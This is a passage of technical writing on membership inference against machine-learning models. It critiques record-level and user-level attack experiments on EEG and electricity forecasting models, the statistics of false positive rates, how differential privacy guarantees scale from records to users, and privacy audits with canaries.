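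If the trainer used only some of a patient's recordings, the ordinary sum of log-likelihood ratios can fail, because it treats every unused recording as evidence against membership. Suppose each recording had an independent chance f of being in the training data, and let LR be its likelihood ratio. The best rule then adds up

log(1 − f + f × LR).

Suppose two of a patient's ten recordings each have a likelihood ratio of 50 and the other eight each have 0.2. Under the ordinary rule, the evidence is 156 to 1 against membership. With f = 0.2, the evidence is about 29 to 1 in favour. No single recording can count heavily against membership, because its contribution is never below log(1 − f).

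If the trainer used just one of a user's 100 recordings but the model memorized it, the highest score may be enough to identify the user. If training raises that recording's score by four standard deviations, the mean score has an AUC of only 0.61, while the highest score has an AUC above 0.9.

When f is unknown, the adversary can estimate it. Łapacz and colleagues treat a collection's scores as a mixture of member and non-member scores and look for the proportion that fits best. To find out how non-members score, they create new versions of the collection's images with a different type of image generator from the one under test. They also pass the original images through part of this second generator, so that both sets of images contain its artefacts.

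No rule can do much better when each record gives only weak evidence and a small share of the user's records were in training. In the earlier example with ten of 100 recordings in training, the mixture rule would raise the AUC only from 0.64 to about 0.65, even if the adversary knew f.

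## A complete run of both games on the same users

Johansson and colleagues played the record-level and user-level games on the same people, with the same models and attacks. Their study shows how much the two games' results can differ and how easily an experiment departs from the game as written. Johansson and Olsson's master's thesis, *Privacy Risks in Time Series Models* (2025), gives further details of the same experiments.

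### The data, the models and the split

The models forecast two kinds of time series. TUH-EEG is an archive of clinical electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each person in the study supplied one minute of signal from three electrodes, measured 250 times a second. ELD contains the electricity use of Portuguese customers, and the study used about 20 months of hourly data. In both datasets, each user's data is 15,000 time steps long.

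Johansson and colleagues call the ELD customers households, but most of those they kept are probably businesses or whole buildings. They kept only customers whose average hourly figure was between 200 and 2,000. Each hourly figure is the sum of four readings in kilowatts, so even the smallest customer used about 50 kilowatts on average, roughly a hundred times as much as a home. Johansson and Olsson removed customers outside this range because such outliers strongly affected the attacks. This makes the results steadier, but it leaves out unusual users, who are often the most at risk.

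Each model takes 100 time steps as input and predicts the next 20, so a record is a window of 120 steps. A new window starts at every step, so each person's 15,000 steps give 15,000 − 120 + 1 = 14,881 records. One window covers about half a second of brain activity or five days of electricity use.

The study compares two types of model, LSTM and N-HiTS. An LSTM reads a series one step at a time and carries a memory forward. N-HiTS, a newer design, adds up forecasts made at several time scales, and it was more accurate on both datasets.

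Johansson and colleagues did five runs, each with a new sample of 100 people from 300 EEG patients or 370 electricity customers. They split each sample into 20 people for training, 20 for validation, 20 for testing and 40 auxiliary people for the adversary, then retrained.

The models fit their training people much better than anyone else, even with early stopping based on the validation people. Relative to the size of the signal, the error of N-HiTS on EEG was 60% higher for test people than for training people, and the LSTM's was 61% higher. On ELD the gaps were 40% and 25%. A gap of 60% looks a lot like the user-level overfitting that Kandpal and colleagues described, although Johansson and colleagues conclude that early stopping effectively prevented overfitting.

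### The two games as printed

In both games b = 1 stands for a member, and the challenger carries out every line except the last.

| Line | Record-level game | User-level game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose I training users at random from the U users in the population | Same |
| 2 | Draw n records from each training user's distribution π_u and join them into a training set | Same |
| 3 | Train the model | Same |
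| 4 | Draw a member record from the training set | Pick a member user from the training users |
| 5 | Draw a non-member record from the test set | Pick a non-member user from the test users |
| 6 | Flip a fair coin to get b | Same |
| 7 | Give the adversary the training algorithm, query access to the model, and the member record if b = 1 or the non-member record if b = 0 | Draw n_c records (at most n) from the member user's distribution if b = 1, or from the non-member user's if b = 0 |
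| 8 | The adversary, who can also sample from π, guesses b | Give the adversary the training algorithm, query access to the model and the n_c records |
| 9 | | The adversary, who can also sample from π, guesses b |

In the main experiments, I is 20, and n and n_c are both 14,881. The non-member record in line 5 comes from someone outside the training data, so a record-level adversary can win partly by recognising people.

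### The attacks

Four of the five attacks rely on 64 shadow models.

- LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, normally uses a classifier's confidence. A forecasting model has none, so Johansson and colleagues substituted seven measures of forecast error, one at a time. The most successful for single records, TS2Vec, uses a separate neural network to summarise the forecast and the true outcome, then measures the distance between the summaries.
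- Multi-Signal LiRA, a new attack, combines six of these measures as if they were independent.
- RMIA, from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, tests how often the evidence for the record beats the same evidence for random records from the population.
- Deep Time Series (DTS), also new, trains a neural network to recognise members directly from forecasts and true outcomes, with no hand-made error measure.
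- The Ensemble attack trains many small classifiers on records whose membership in the target's training set it already knows, and counts their votes.

For the user-level game, each attack multiplies the scores of all of a person's records.

### What the attacks found

The table gives the percentage of members found, averaged over the five runs. Record-level figures are at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, and user-level figures are at a measured FPR of 0%. All LiRA results use TS2Vec. Each "best" column shows whichever of 16 attack versions did best in that column.

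| Data and model | Records, LiRA online | Users, LiRA online | Records, best online | Users, best online | Records, best offline | Users, best offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, N-HiTS | 7.41 | 100 | 23.32 | 100 | 2.37 | 42 |
| EEG, LSTM | 3.57 | 31 | 3.79 | 41 | 2.12 | 19 |
| ELD, N-HiTS | 2.16 | 48 | 6.66 | 73 | 0.89 | 13 |
| ELD, LSTM | 3.50 | 33 | 4.78 | 38 | 1.29 | 9 |

In the top row, the same attack on the same model finds about one record in 14 but every single person.

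In the user columns, one false alarm among the 20 non-members is already a rate of 5%, so Johansson and colleagues put the threshold at the highest score of any non-member and count the members above it. If an adversary gave people random scores, each member would have a 1 in 21 chance of outscoring all 20 non-members. Guessing would therefore find 4.8% of users on average, compared with 0.1% of records in the record columns. The best offline results on ELD, 13% and 9%, aren't far above 4.8%, especially as they are the best of 16 attempts.

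The two games can also rank models differently. On ELD, LiRA finds more records in the LSTM than in N-HiTS (3.50% against 2.16%) but fewer users (33% against 48%). This could be chance, because the results vary so much between runs, but it contradicts Johansson and Olsson's statement that N-HiTS is more vulnerable on every dataset and measure. The games can rank attacks differently too. On the EEG N-HiTS model, DTS finds three times as many records as LiRA but slightly fewer users, at 96%.

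Choosing the best error measure for each game after seeing the results can make the gap between the games look wider. Johansson and Olsson report that RMIA found 1.19% of records and 73% of users on ELD with N-HiTS, but the two figures come from different error measures. RMIA found 1.19% of records and 59% of users with the first measure, and 0.97% of records and 73% of users with the second.

It is unclear why brain recordings leak more than electricity use. Johansson and colleagues point out that the EEG data has three channels instead of one, that brain signals are highly individual, and that EEG is sampled far more often, but they didn't test these explanations separately. Overfitting doesn't explain the difference between the two EEG models, because the LSTM's error gap was as large as that of N-HiTS, yet it leaked the membership of far fewer users.

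The Ensemble attack did worst, even though it was given some of the correct answers in advance. It found almost no records at the stated rates and between 0% and 15% of users. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (2024), Koren and colleagues reported that it found 44% of records at a 1% FPR, also against an LSTM trained on TUH-EEG. Johansson and Olsson suspect that the earlier model fitted its data badly, because its reported test error was millions of times larger than theirs, but they add that the error may have been on a different scale.

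### The drop from online to offline

Offline LiRA with TS2Vec found only 0.33% of records and 8% of users on the EEG N-HiTS model, down from 7.41% and 100%. Carlini and colleagues saw a far smaller drop on images. RMIA declined less and had the highest offline user-level result, 42%, but with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points between runs.

Johansson and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because there are few people and they differ greatly from one another. Offline shadow models learn only from the auxiliary group, and 40 people may not represent another 40 well. This is plausible, but their test of population size used only online attacks, so it can't show whether the gap would close with more people.

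The online attacks may also have an advantage unrelated to the person in the challenge. On average, an online shadow model shares ten of its 20 training people with the target model, while an offline one shares none. This overlap may help online shadow models imitate the target better.

### More people, longer forecasts and fewer records

Johansson and colleagues also varied the size of the population, the length of the forecast and the share of each person's records that the adversary sees. All three tests used online attacks.

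The attacks found fewer records and fewer users as the total population grew from 50 to 100 to 200 people, with 10, 20 and 40 of them in training. The drop for records is good evidence that a larger population gives some protection. The drop for users is partly an effect of the measure, because the number of non-members also grew from 10 to 40, and the highest of 40 non-member scores is usually higher than the highest of 10. An adversary who guessed would drop from 9.1% to 2.4% without any change in the models. A fair comparison would use the same number of non-members each time.

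Single records became easier to detect as the forecasts grew from 5 to 80 steps. A longer forecast gives the adversary more predicted values to compare with the true ones. At the user level, DTS kept improving with length, while both kinds of LiRA peaked at around 20 steps and then declined. Johansson and Olsson ran this test on only one split of the people, so the decline may not be general.

On EEG data, the attacks on users remained strong when the adversary saw only a small share of each person's windows. However, the windows overlap so heavily that a random 5% of them, or 744 windows, covers nearly the whole recording. The probability that all 744 miss a given time step is about 0.95¹²⁰, or 0.2%. The shadow models in this test had also trained on complete recordings. To find out what a short excerpt reveals, the hospital would have to give the adversary a continuous stretch, such as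 three seconds out of the minute, and limit the shadow models to the same stretch.

(A further test added differential privacy noise during training, but attacked only single records.)

### Where the experiments depart from the games

The most important difference, already noted, is in line 7 of the user-level game. As printed, that line describes user inference, but the adversary in the main experiments received the training records themselves.

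Johansson and colleagues write that they mean to study adversaries who hold training records, so the error is in line 7 as printed. Corrected, it would read: "Take n_c records from the member user's part of the training set if b = 1, or from the non-member user's part of the test set if b = 0."

The printed version of the game would also have been worth playing. Johansson and Olsson mention that most of the EEG patients had recordings from several sessions, but they compared these sessions only to find corrupted data. Training on one session and using another as the challenge would have shown how much of the 100% result depends on the adversary having the exact training records.

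The other major difference is the adversary's data. Both games let the adversary sample from π, but the online adversary trains its shadow models on the complete data of all 40 people in the training and test groups. The offline adversary uses only auxiliary people's data, which is much closer to the games' written rules. The study's best user-level result on EEG for an adversary with the access the games describe is therefore 42%. The 100% result came from an adversary who already has the whole training set and has to determine which half of the 40 people were used for training.

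An adversary could train on the challenge without breaking the printed rules, since it receives the user's records in line 8 and no rule forbids using them. It would train on one patient's records together with those of auxiliary people. The study doesn't include this attack, whose results would probably fall between the offline and online ones. This attack also best matches an outsider who has a single patient's file.

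Several smaller differences matter to anyone who wants to repeat the work.

- Line 2 draws records independently, but the experiment's windows overlap.
- The games train a new model for every guess. The experiment trains one model per run and asks about everyone, which makes it the fixed-model game of Ye and colleagues, repeated five times.
- The adversary in the games outputs a guess. The experiment's attacks output only scores, and Johansson and colleagues chose the thresholds afterwards with the right answers in hand. Johansson and Olsson acknowledge that a real adversary would have to set its threshold in advance, and they see no obvious way to do so for DTS.
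- Johansson and Olsson rescaled the data using statistics from all 100 people, including the test and auxiliary groups. This treats members and non-members alike, so it probably doesn't favour the attacks much, but an outsider couldn't do it.
- The printed formula for offline LiRA gives higher scores to larger errors. Members usually have smaller errors, so anyone who reimplements the attack has to reverse the sign.

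### How many non-members an error rate needs

When N-HiTS was trained on EEG data, LiRA scored every training person above every test person in all five runs. Random scores would have about a 1 in 138 billion chance of separating the two groups this way in a single run, so the model certainly leaks membership information. It is far less certain how often the attack would wrongly flag someone whose data wasn't used for training.

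Suppose the true false positive rate is p and the 20 non-members are independent. The chance of no false alarms is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

The result for one run is therefore compatible with an attack that wrongly labels up to about one non-member in seven as a member. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Twenty patients without a bad reaction likewise don't show that a drug is safe.

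The formula usually assumes a threshold chosen before looking at the scores. Here the threshold was the highest non-member score, but the limit still holds. The true rate at that threshold can exceed p only if all 20 non-members scored below the level that a share p of all non-members would exceed, and the probability of this is again (1 − p)²⁰.

A false positive rate of 13.9% would make the attack nearly useless as evidence that any particular candidate is a member. If one candidate in ten were a member, more than half of the candidates it flagged would be non-members, even if it caught every member.

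The true positive rate is uncertain in the same way. Finding all 20 members is compatible with an underlying rate as low as 86.1%.

For larger groups, an auditor can use the rule of three, a shortcut that *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes as standard in drug safety. If none of n people has the event, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. The table gives the number of non-member users an auditor needs in order to show, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is below a stated level.

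| Rate to stay below | Users needed with no false alarm | Users needed with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Many datasets have too few users to reach these numbers. ELD has 370 customers, so even if all of them were non-members and none caused a false alarm, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 0.8%. Under the same assumptions, the limit would be 0.2% for the TUH-EEG archive, which has around 1,500 people, and at best 22.1% for a hospital with 12 test patients.

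Adding up the five runs doesn't help in this study. Each run has a false positive rate of 0% by construction, because the threshold moves to wherever the highest non-member happens to be, so "no false alarms in 100" is not a finding. If Johansson and colleagues had fixed one threshold beforehand and still seen no false alarms among the 100 test places, the limit would have dropped to about 3%. (Some people may have filled more than one place, so even this is a little optimistic.)

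### Why thousands of windows don't replace people

The study has 20 × 14,881 = 297,620 non-member windows in each run, but they are not independent. If they were, they would be more than enough to measure a rate of 0.1% or even 0.01%.

Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, compare two ways to test whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. A researcher could weigh one brain of each sex five times, or five brains of each sex once. Both methods produce ten numbers, but the first can't show whether the sexes differ, because it involves only one male and one female. Repeated measurements of the same animal make the measurement more precise but don't increase the sample size. Counting them as separate samples is called pseudoreplication, and Lazic and colleagues found it in 46% of the 200 animal studies they checked.

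Their rule of thumb is that "sample size is where you randomise". Johansson and colleagues randomly assigned people to training or testing, keeping all of each person's windows together. The sample size for a question about people is therefore 40, with 20 in each group, however many windows each person supplies. Cutting the recordings at 500 measurements a second instead of 250 would double the number of windows but would not make a false positive rate for users any more certain.

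This mistake is especially likely with brain data, because researchers can take thousands of measurements from a few subjects. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) reviewed one issue of a leading neuroscience journal. He found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%.

The record-level results are also less certain than the number of windows suggests. At an FPR of 0.01%, the threshold allows 29 false alarms among the 297,620 windows. Since a new window starts at every time step, 29 consecutive windows span only 148 steps, or 0.6 seconds of one person's EEG. A single unusual twitch in one recording could therefore set the threshold for the whole experiment.

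If the 297,620 member windows were independent, LiRA's 7.41% would have a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.97 points, roughly 20 times as large. Each run uses different people and a newly trained model, and these evidently affect the result far more than the number of windows from each person.

If the scores of one person's windows had a correlation of 0.1, each person would again count as at most ten independent records. The 20 non-members would then count as at most 200 independent records, and by the rule of three, zero false alarms in 200 records shows only that the false-alarm rate is below 1.5%.

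Retraining can provide more information from a small group, but mostly about that group. The hospital could treat each of its 64 shadow models as the target in turn, each with 20 people left out of training, and get 1,280 non-member verdicts from the same 40 people. Each split is a new random assignment, so these verdicts add information about how often the attack would wrongly label one of these 40 people a member. They add very little about patients in general. If one patient in 200 has a brain signal that always looks like a member's, a group of 40 will most likely contain no such patient, and retraining on the same group won't reveal the problem.

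### Two figures on different scales

The 7.41% and 100% figures allow different numbers of false alarms, so their ratio doesn't mean that the user-level attack is 13 times as strong. The number allowed at a given false-alarm rate depends on the number of non-members, as *ImpMIA* (2025) illustrates with single records. A rate of 0.01% allows two false alarms among 25,000 non-members and five among 55,000. The paper's attack did better at that rate with the larger group, although it had more non-members to sort through.

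Twenty non-members are too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1% in the user-level game. If the threshold is set at the highest of their 20 scores, the actual false positive rate is 4.8% on average, the same 1 in 21 as before. The user-level figure is therefore closer to the share of members found at a false positive rate of about 5%, almost 50 times the 0.1% used for the record-level figure.

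A rough calculation makes them comparable. LiRA's AUC for single records was 0.822 against N-HiTS on EEG and 0.672 against the LSTM on ELD. If the scores were normally distributed, the attack would find about 36% of records in the first case and 15% in the second, at an FPR of 4.8%.

| Data and model | Records at 0.1% FPR, measured | Records at 4.8% FPR, estimated | Users at 0% measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
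| EEG, N-HiTS | 7.41% | 36% | 100% |
| EEG, LSTM | 3.57% | 13% | 31% |
| ELD, N-HiTS | 2.16% | 15% | 48% |
| ELD, LSTM | 3.50% | 15% | 33% |

Users are still two to three times as easy to detect as single records, so the study's main conclusion holds, but much of the apparent gap came from the choice of false positive rates. Anyone who runs both games can avoid this problem by reporting both results at the same false positive rate, one high enough to measure with the number of users available, such as 5% or 10%. The user-level result should also be given as counts. In this study, the attack found 20 of 20 members and flagged 0 of 20 non-members, which puts an upper limit of 13.9% on the false positive rate.

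## Checking a differential privacy guarantee against the right game

Every result so far comes from particular attacks, and a better attack could find more. Differential privacy limits all attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet, but only for a certain kind of change to the training data. If the hospital plays a game that makes a bigger change, the limit doesn't apply to its results.

### The guarantee and its unit

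Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except for one unit of data. A training algorithm M, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped. If ε is small, training on either dataset produces any given kind of model with nearly the same probability. The term δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the e^ε limit, and the guarantee is called pure when δ = 0.

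The formula leaves the unit undefined. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the most common definition, in which neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record. Kandpal and colleagues also give a user-level version, in which the datasets differ by everything one user contributed.

In DP-SGD, the usual training method, the unit of privacy depends on whose changes the algorithm limits. At each step, the algorithm computes the change each record would make to the model's weights. It shrinks ("clips") any change longer than a fixed length, adds the changes together, and adds random noise in proportion to that length. The noise can then hide any one record. To hide all of a patient's records, the algorithm has to clip their combined change instead.

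The hospital can match the guarantee to the game by checking how the training data differs between a member round and a non-member round.

| Game | What differs | Guarantee that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Record-level, with held-back recordings from training patients as non-members | One recording, exchanged for another | Record-level |
| Record-level, with unseen patients' recordings as non-members | A patient's whole contribution | User-level |
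| User-level | A patient's whole contribution | User-level |
| User inference | A patient's whole contribution | User-level |

The second row is easy to get wrong because the adversary holds a single recording, but when that recording comes from an unseen patient, the model has trained on none of that patient's data. In the earlier example, 0.10 of the attack's advantage came from memorisation of the recording and 0.60 from recognising the patient. A record-level guarantee limits the 0.10 but has little effect on the 0.60.

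The differential privacy guarantee covers user inference even though the adversary never sees a training record. The guarantee holds for every set S of models, and Kandpal and colleagues point out that S can be the set of all models that give the adversary's fresh documents a score below some threshold.

### From ε to a limit on advantage

Let S be the set of models for which the adversary answers "member". The probability of S is then the TPR when the unit is in the training data and the FPR when it isn't. With δ = 0, the guarantee gives two inequalities, one for the answer "member" and one for "non-member":

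TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR).

Write A for the advantage, TPR − FPR. Subtracting FPR from both sides of the first inequality gives A ≤ (e^ε − 1) × FPR. Subtracting 1 − TPR from both sides of the second gives A ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (1 − TPR). Adding these together,

2A ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (FPR + 1 − TPR) = (e^ε − 1) × (1 − A),

and solving for A,

A ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

The same two inequalities also limit the share of members that an adversary can find at a fixed false positive rate.

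| ε | Highest possible advantage | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 46.2% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 99.3% |

A guarantee of ε = 2 still allows a large advantage, but an adversary who must keep false accusations rare will find few members. By ε = 5, the bounds in both columns rule out little.

### What fifty recordings do to the guarantee

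Suppose the hospital trains with ε = 0.1 for single recordings, and one patient contributes 50. We can get from the dataset without the patient to the dataset with the patient by adding the recordings one at a time. Each addition produces a neighbouring dataset, so it can multiply a probability by at most e^0.1. Fifty additions can multiply it by at most e^5, or about 148. In general, a record-level ε becomes kε for a user with k records, a result known as group privacy.

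The limit on the adversary's advantage therefore rises from 5.0% for one recording to 98.7% for the patient.

If δ isn't zero, it grows even faster. Each step adds another δ, and the later steps multiply what has already built up, so the total is

δ × (1 + e^ε + e^2ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

With δ = 0.00001, this comes to 0.014, which is 1,400 times the original δ. A simpler formula, k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ, rounds every term up to the largest one and gives about 0.07.

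The calculation assumes the worst case, in which all 50 recordings push the model the same way and the adversary can detect the whole effect. A real patient's recordings may affect the model much less, so the calculation doesn't show that an attack would succeed. But the hospital no longer has a proof that no attack can work, so it has to test particular attacks instead.

A record-level ε of 0.002 would restore the 5% limit for this patient but would require far more noise. Using at most five recordings from each patient instead would lower the limit to 24.5%.

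Overlapping windows make the record-level guarantee even weaker. In the forecasting data of Johansson and colleagues, a single measurement can appear in 120 windows, so hiding even one measurement requires group privacy. Each person has 14,881 windows, so an ε of 0.1 per window becomes an ε of 1,488 per person.

### Adding a patient or replacing one

In a user-level game, the challenger can replace the target user with someone else, as Mahloujifar and colleagues do, or leave the target out, as Suri and colleagues do. As with single records, replacing a user takes two steps, a removal and an addition, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a user becomes a weaker guarantee of 2ε for replacing one.

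If the hospital's software reports ε = 1 for adding or removing a patient, the advantage in Suri and colleagues' game can't exceed 46%. In a replacement game, it could reach 76%. An attack with an advantage of 60% would refute the guarantee in the first game but not in the second.

The same argument shows how a user-level guarantee protects a single recording. Deleting that recording is equivalent to two user-level changes, removing the patient entirely and then adding the patient back without it. The recording therefore has a guarantee of at most 2ε, however many other recordings the patient has.

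### Record-level noise against user inference

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether record-level privacy stops user inference. They fine-tuned their small language model on the Enron emails with a private training method that clips each email's contribution and adds noise. The attacker had other emails from the same people. The table also gives the number of people behind each percentage.

| | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 32 | No privacy |
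|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 64.7% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 88.1% |
| Members found at 1% FPR | 8.8% (6 people) | 8.8% (6) | 10.3% (7) | 4.4% (3) |
| Members found at 5% FPR | 11.8% (8) | 10.3% (7) | 10.3% (7) | 27.9% (19) |
| Loss on validation emails | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.67 | 2.43 |

With privacy noise, the AUC fell sharply, but the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate doubled. The experiment doesn't show that the noise made anyone easier to find, because the increase was only from three of the 68 members to six, and the threshold at a 1% rate depends on one non-member's score.

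The 68 members supplied about 41,000 training emails, or about 600 each, so a guarantee of ε = 2 per email becomes about ε = 1,200 for an average person. That guarantee is worthless, but the attack still got much weaker, which shows that a guarantee and an attack can give very different impressions of privacy.

The noise level doesn't seem to explain the result. The AUC was almost the same at ε = 2 as at ε = 32, and with this few people a difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. A likelier explanation is that the private models learned less. Ordinary training reached a lower loss than the ε = 32 model after a third of one pass through the data. A fairer test would compare each private model with an ordinary one stopped at the same loss.

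Private training was also slow, at 24 hours per model compared with 1.5 hours.

### Noise for images, people and organisations

Suri and colleagues compared three units of privacy by training their handwriting classifier jointly across 16 organisations, with ε = 4 for a single image, a writer or an organisation. To protect a writer, the algorithm averages the changes from all of that writer's images in a training batch, clips the average and adds noise. To protect an organisation, it adds noise to each organisation's contribution separately.

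The attacker had other images from the same writers. The advantage column follows from the attack accuracies in the paper.

| Unit protected | Attack accuracy | Advantage | Attack F1 | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.64 | 0.83 | 91.9% |
| Image | 73% | 0.46 | 0.76 | 85.1% |
| Writer | 65% | 0.30 | 0.72 | 81.5% |
| Organisation | 51% | 0.02 | 0.67 | 41.0% |

Protecting writers worked better than protecting images but lowered accuracy by another 3.6 points. The remaining advantage against writers was 0.30, which is well above random. Suri and colleagues describe this risk as near random, presumably because the F1 score of 0.72 is close to the baseline of 0.67. The advantage is also far below the 0.96 that ε = 4 permits, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better attack could do more damage.

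Organisation-level noise stopped the attack but ruined the classifier. Suri and colleagues call the organisation-level guarantee strictly stronger than a writer-level one, but this may not hold when each writer's images are spread across all 16 organisations. Unless the calculation already adds up the privacy loss across organisations, ε = 4 for each organisation guarantees a writer only ε = 16 × 4 = 64.

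Exact training images gave the attacker no real benefit over other images from the same writer, with either image-level or writer-level noise.

Stronger guarantees cost more. At ε = 0.5, the classifier's accuracy fell to 68.9% with protection for images and 57.4% with protection for writers.

### A test of single windows

Johansson and colleagues' experiment shows why the unit of privacy needs checking even when the attack looks record-level. They trained the N-HiTS forecasting model on electricity data with DP-SGD and attacked single windows. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their Deep Time Series attack identified 7.12% of training windows when the model was trained without protection and 3.26% when it was trained with the most noise. Forecast errors relative to the size of the signal rose by about 20%.

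Clipping alone, without noise, had already cut the attack to 5.69%. It accounted for more than a third of the improvement, even though it provides no differential privacy at any ε. Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, found that clipping alone had no effect on user inference against their news model.

Johansson and colleagues give the noise levels but no ε, so nobody can compare the results with a guarantee. Even a stated ε for single windows wouldn't limit the attacker's success in this game, because its non-members come from unseen customers. They also didn't run the user-level attack on the protected models, which leaves the more serious risk untested. User-level attacks had found up to 73% of customers on the unprotected version of this model.

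### What user-level training demands

The obvious remedy is to train with a user-level guarantee from the start. Kandpal and colleagues listed the obstacles to doing this for language models as of 2023. By then, companies already used such training for small models on phones.

The first is the number of people, because noise large enough to hide any one user also obscures what the model learns unless there are many others. Studies of user-level privacy commonly use data from 100,000 people or more, and one popular collection has about 350,000. Kandpal and colleagues consider the roughly 150 users in the Enron data definitely too few, and the roughly 3,000 websites in their news collection still somewhat few. A hospital with 60 patients is very unlikely to get a useful model with a strong guarantee.

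The training software also has to select users and then take some records from each, which standard software doesn't do. The developer must decide how much each user may contribute to one step and how many steps that user may join. Every record has to belong to exactly one user, but an email thread has several authors. If the software assigns the thread to one of them, removing another author's data leaves some of that author's words in the training set.

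### Turning a game into a lower bound on ε

A privacy proof assumes that the software implements the mathematics correctly. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations of their guarantees. Their tool inspects the software's internal steps, which helps developers locate a mistake. A membership inference game can show that something is wrong without access to the code, but it can't locate the mistake.

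The auditor rearranges the privacy inequalities to get

ε ≥ log[(TPR − δ) / FPR]

and the matching expression with true negatives and false negatives. If an attack reliably finds 20% of members at a 1% false positive rate, ε must be at least log 20, or about 3. A claim of ε = 1 is then false.

Dorseuil and colleagues describe the standard procedure, in which the auditor fixes a dataset and designs a canary, a piece of data that should be easy to detect. The auditor then trains many models with the canary and many without, runs the attack on each, and counts the errors. Because the counts come from a limited number of models, the auditor uses the highest error rates that are statistically plausible.

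An audit of a user-level guarantee must use a whole user as the canary. If the canary is a single recording, the software could pass the audit even if it clips per recording instead of per patient.

The number of models limits how large an ε the audit can show. Suppose the hospital trains 20 models with an invented patient and 20 without, and the attack classifies all 40 correctly. At 95% confidence, each error rate could still be as high as 16.8%, so the audit shows only that ε is at least log(83.2/16.8) = 1.6. For the audit to show that ε is at least 5, the attack would have to classify 1,100 models without an error.

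Dorseuil and colleagues found that many published audits try several thresholds on the same results and report whichever gives the highest bound, so chance can inflate it. When they reanalysed earlier audits, the reported bounds exceeded the proven ε up to four times as often as the stated confidence allows. Valid methods gave bounds that were 5% to 93% lower.

One valid method is to choose the threshold using some of the models and measure the error rates on the rest. Another is to list the thresholds in advance and require a higher confidence level for each. If the hospital lists ten thresholds, its perfect result on 40 models supports an ε of only about 1.05.

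Training so many models often takes too much compute. An auditor can instead plant many canaries in one training run, with a separate coin flip for each, and count the correct guesses. The guesses aren't independent, because they all concern the same model, so the auditor needs a different formula that allows for this.

A low result from any audit is weak evidence of privacy. Kandpal and colleagues' unprotected Enron model had no guarantee, which amounts to an infinite ε. Yet putting the published error rates for their attack into the formula above gives an ε below 2, even before allowing for chance.

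### An audit with invented users

Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, audited a user-level guarantee for Private Evolution, a method that produces artificial text resembling users' private text without training a model on it. One round works as follows:

1. A server sends every participating user the same list of 8,192 candidate texts.
2. For each private record, the user's device votes for the five most similar candidates.
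3. The device divides its votes by their total number and, if necessary, scales them down to a fixed maximum size.
4. The system adds up everyone's votes, adds noise in proportion to that maximum, and releases the totals.
5. The server keeps the most popular candidates and generates new ones from the results.

Step 3 makes the user the unit of privacy. Someone with 64 records can have no more influence than someone with one, so ε doesn't grow with the number of records. Each additional round increases ε, which weakens the guarantee. In one six-round experiment, ε rose from 1.345 after the first round to 2.000 after the last.

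The adversary is the server, which follows the rules but tries to work out whether a certain user, the canary, took part. It can replace 64 of the candidates with probes, which are texts it expects the canary's device to vote for. In non-member rounds, the canary is absent. In member rounds, the canary is on the list of eligible users but, like everyone else on it, has only a 10% chance of taking part. Adding the canary doesn't remove anyone else, so the game matches a guarantee for adding or removing a user.

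Aketi and colleagues tried canaries based on real users and others whose records are random strings. Real users almost never vote for random strings, so a canary's votes for such probes stand out. The researchers designed the probes with one group of 500 users, set the threshold with another 500, and measured the error rates on a third group of 1,000. Using separate groups avoids the bias that Dorseuil and colleagues describe.

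The guarantee for one round was ε = 1.695. The table gives the highest lower bound among five canaries, on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses and on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets.

| Canary and probes | Yelp | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|
| Real user, best-chosen paraphrases | 0.560 | 0.682 |
| Random strings, best-chosen | 1.110 | 1.088 |

With no probes, the bound was 0.268 on Yelp and 0.252 on Sentiment140, though another table in the paper gives 0.247 and 0.475.

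Aketi and colleagues conclude that attacks with natural text achieve only a small part of the leakage the guarantee permits, but this result depends on the candidate list. When they generated the list from a few public examples, so that it resembled real tweets more closely, the bound for paraphrases on Sentiment140 rose to 0.932, more than half the guarantee. On Yelp, the same change lowered the bound to 0.439.

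The gap between 1.110 and 1.695 probably reflects the audit's limited number of trials rather than the existence of a much better attack. In the paper's simplified model of the votes, the random-string canary can reach 1.695, but only with a threshold so strict that false positives occur about nine times in a million. The audit used a million trials for each side of the game, too few to measure such a rare event precisely. With the paper's confidence limits, even a perfect canary should produce a bound of only about 1.0.

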